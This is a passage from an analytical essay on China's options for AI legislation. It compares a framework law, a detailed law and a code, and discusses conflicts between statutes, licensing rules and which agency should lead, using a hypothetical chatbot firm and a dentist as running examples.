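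Such limits weaken a ministry's enforcement powers. If salaries and servers cost the firm 500,000 yuan a month, waiting two months for the service filing costs it a million yuan. That is ten times the maximum fine that a departmental rule could normally set for launching early. An order to take the chatbot offline would be a greater threat to the firm. But a departmental rule cannot create the penalty of suspending a business, and the 2021 notice forbids ministries to disguise penalties as other measures. Officials would have a firmer legal basis for the order if they issued it under one of the three general statutes.

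When two texts conflict, the higher-ranking one prevails. Departmental rules have equal authority, and the State Council decides between them if they are inconsistent. When two laws from the same body conflict, Article 103 of the Legislation Law gives special provisions priority over general ones and new provisions priority over old ones.

A new AI law could make it harder to apply the rules that newer provisions prevail over older ones and special provisions over general ones. For example, a conflict could arise if the AI law let developers train on public web pages, but a dentist had told an AI firm to leave hers out, as the Personal Information Protection Law allows. The firm would argue that the AI law is both newer and more specific because it deals with training. The dentist would argue that the AI law is general and that the older law is the special one on personal information. If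 nobody could determine which provision applied, the NPC Standing Committee would decide under Article 105 of the Legislation Law. The drafters could avoid this by stating in the AI law which law prevails.

Drafters would also have to consider existing models. New laws normally do not apply to past conduct, but Article 104 of the Legislation Law allows exceptions that better protect people's rights. A rule that merely legalised training would therefore not excuse a firm's earlier scraping, but a new right to correct a model's false answers might apply to a model trained before the law took effect.

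### A framework law, a detailed law or a code

The legislature could join the areas in at least three ways. A framework law might have 30 articles of definitions, principles and references to existing statutes. A detailed law would set its own duties and penalties, as the longer expert drafts do. A code would merge the older laws into a single text that replaces them. The table shows how each form could affect the firm and the dentist, though much would depend on the drafting.

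| | Framework law | Detailed law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped text | A principle, with the details still uncertain | A clear rule on training, and possibly a copyright exception | The same rule, without a clash between statutes |
| Rented chips | A promise of state support | A default rule for failed jobs | The same |
| Foreign search tool | No change | A duty to record or test components | The same, beside the rules on network flaws |
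| The two filings | Both remain, with a firmer legal basis | One licence could replace them | One licence could replace them |
| Fines | Those in existing rules | A new scale, probably reaching millions of yuan | One scale for all areas |
| The dentist's claim | Much as now | Access to records, and a duty on the firm to prove it took care | The same rights, in one place |

Under a framework law, the firm would still have to take nearly every step it takes now, though it might save work if the law made regulators accept each other's test results. The dentist would gain very little. Even if the law said that developers, providers and users must each take responsibility, a judge would still have no rule for dividing the dentist's loss between the firm and the developers of a free tool.

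The legislature could make a short AI law more useful by changing older rules at the same time. Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng said in May 2026 that China had already amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 through seven packages of changes, Huanqiu reported. A similar package could merge the two filings and add a training exception to the Copyright Law.

**A detailed law** would change much more. Turning the service filing into a licence would help regulators, but it would also give firms rights they can't count on now. Under the Licensing Law, the rules that create a licence must specify the agency, conditions, procedure and time limit. Officials have 20 days to decide, which can be extended by ten, unless another law or regulation sets a different period. If they refuse, they must give reasons and tell the firm that it can appeal or sue. Guangzhou's guide to the service filing sets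 no such deadline. An AI law might well allow more than 20 days for testing a model, but the firm would know the time limit.

In return, the firm would face larger fines and probably new duties, such as keeping a list of its components. It could also have more paperwork if the drafters added a licence without abolishing the two filings.

The dentist would gain most from a detailed law. It could make the firm hand over the search tool's log, which would show that the tool had mixed up two people. It could also make the firm prove that it had taken care, whatever kind of claim she brought. But she might lose any claim over the scraping itself if the law gave firms a clear right to train on public pages.

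**A code** would be the most thorough choice and by far the most work. China has made codes before, including the Civil Code, which replaced nine earlier laws in 2021. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University also mentions a new Ecological and Environmental Code in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan. But the older laws on data and networks cover more than AI. The Personal Information Protection Law also covers the dentist's patient records, and the Cybersecurity Law covers her clinic's network. If an AI code absorbed those laws, it would leave data and networks unrelated to AI uncovered, so the drafters would need to write a code for digital technology in general.

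For the firm, a code would settle which statute prevails and give terms such as "provider" one meaning. It would not reduce the firm's duties unless the drafters also cut some. The firm would have to revise its contracts and internal manuals, since they cite articles that would no longer exist. The dentist and her lawyer could find her rights more easily, but they might have to wait years for the code. None of the official plans mentions a code, which makes it the least likely of the three.

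### One law or many

Legislators have not settled on a form for the law. Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) in March that the level and form of AI legislation still needed study. In April, MLex (*China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount*, 2026) saw both new priorities and continuity with earlier thinking in an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the committee's legislative office.

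Legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng gave Legal Daily three reasons for regulating AI field by field before passing a unified law. He said that short, targeted rules have worked so far. He also said that AI's uses differ so much that separate rules fit them better, while a law that tries to cover everything may contain only empty principles. Finally, he said that the drafters of a later national law will be able to learn from court cases, local laws and trial programs.

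Other scholars share his preference for small steps. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, describes how Chinese regulators have stepped in when particular uses of AI began to cause public concern. Zhang also helped to write the 2024 scholars' draft, so people who favor this method can evidently still want a general law. Yao Xu makes a similar case in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), noting that a new technology's wider effects may take about ten years to appear.

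The best objection to Zhi is that some problems do not belong to any single field. The firm's search tool could be part of a chatbot, a car or a bank's software. Separate rules for each use would not settle who pays when the tool confuses two people, unless every ministry happened to write the same answer. It is also unclear when Zhi's conditions for a unified law would be met, because they require lawmakers to understand how AI develops and how industry uses it, and both keep changing. Waiting for those conditions could make AI more expensive to control. Several experts told Procuratorate Daily about the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology is easiest to control early on, when its risks are hard to foresee, and has become expensive to control by the time they are clear.

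Dai Xin would start with his framework of shared values and decision-making powers. He also wants companies to have a clear path to compliance for their data, models and products, with some room for trial and error.

Zhi's worry about empty principles applies to the part on values. If the law required the firm to respect fairness and dignity, the firm would not know whether it could scrape the dentist's page. The part on powers is more promising, though making the CAC the coordinator for personal information did not end divided supervision there. Dai's idea would help most if it consisted of a few definite clauses, such as one naming the agency that decides when two regulators disagree about the same model.

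China may not need a new law to allow trial and error. Article 16 of the Legislation Law already lets the legislature suspend parts of a law for a limited time and purpose, and then amend the law if the trial works.

A third group is mainly concerned about gaps between ministries' rules. Procuratorate Daily says the traditional method, in which each ministry legislates for its own area, is likely to produce a "governance gap". Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the lawyers' association in Sichuan, told Global Times that the present rules are "fragmented" and that China still lacks a higher-ranking law that sets general principles, basic systems and the division of powers.

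Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes a strong case for pursuing AI's legislative goals largely through existing laws. Lawmakers would keep revising those laws as problems appear, as they are doing for cars. The road safety bill has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). For the Chengdu firm, amendments to the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law could settle the question of scraped text, and an administrative regulation could give the service filing a proper legal basis.

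That would leave three matters from the firm's case that don't seem to belong in any existing statute: the unchecked search tool, the division of loss between companies, and the choice of a lead agency. These are the best argument for a general law, which could be short.

Liu Yanhong, of China University of Political Science and Law, argues that a single unified law does not suit a technology developing this fast, and that scattered laws cannot supervise its risks systematically. She proposes a "coordinated" model that would combine adaptability with a coherent system. Hardly anyone would object to that goal, but people disagree about which matters should go into the shared law, and calling the model "coordinated" does not settle that question.

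### Which agency would lead

Neither the CAC nor the NDRC can put itself in charge, because Article 91 of the Legislation Law forbids a ministry from using its own rules to expand its powers without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. Either the legislature or the State Council would have to decide who is in charge.

The agency that promotes the bill may not be the one that enforces the law. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has publicly supported the bill more than once. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*), NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised at a press conference to speed up the AI law, which he wanted to offer a distinctively Chinese approach to governing AI. But in the same month, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the results of the campaign against unlawful AI products. Merits & Tree's July newsletter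 lists both items.

The CAC has more experience, since it already tests chatbots, runs both filings and takes complaints from the public. But its work has centred on online content and data, which is poor preparation for judging a medical scanner or a self-driving car. It might also treat a model's political output as more urgent than its ability to help with a cyberattack, though the safety framework written under the CAC's guidance covers such risks.

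The NDRC has a wider view of the economy and is used to dealing with many ministries, which would help with computing capacity and supply chains. But it is also responsible for growth, and wanting AI adopted quickly would give it a reason to be lenient with AI suppliers. It would also need to hire or train staff who can test models, or borrow them from the CAC.

The first model law proposed a new AI office, which would avoid the need to choose between existing agencies. But until the office took over powers from those agencies, a firm would have one more regulator to deal with.

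Existing law partly settles disputes over which agency handles a case. If two agencies want to punish the firm, they must negotiate, and if that fails, their common superior decides. Under the State Council's 2021 notice, justice departments should also help coordinate when the agencies belong to different ministries. These rules cover penalties but not the approvals the firm needs before launch.

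The Licensing Law has a model for approvals that an AI law could copy. When several departments of a local government share a licence, the government must name one of them to take the application, pass it to the others and collect their opinions. Under a national version, the firm could send one set of documents to the CAC. If the chatbot later began giving medical advice, the CAC would bring in the health regulator. This would be easier to agree on than a single powerful regulator because each ministry would keep a role in the decision, but it would need a deadline so that the slowest ministry didn't hold up approval.

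The dentist needs something simpler, a single place to complain that cannot send her elsewhere. The CAC's complaints platform could do this if the law required it to pass her case to the right regulator and tell her the result. She would still have to go to court for compensation. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November the NPC Standing Committee adopted a law on public-interest litigation by prosecutors. Prosecutors might act if the chatbot had confused hundreds of people, but one dentist with a damaged reputation would probably have to bring her own case.
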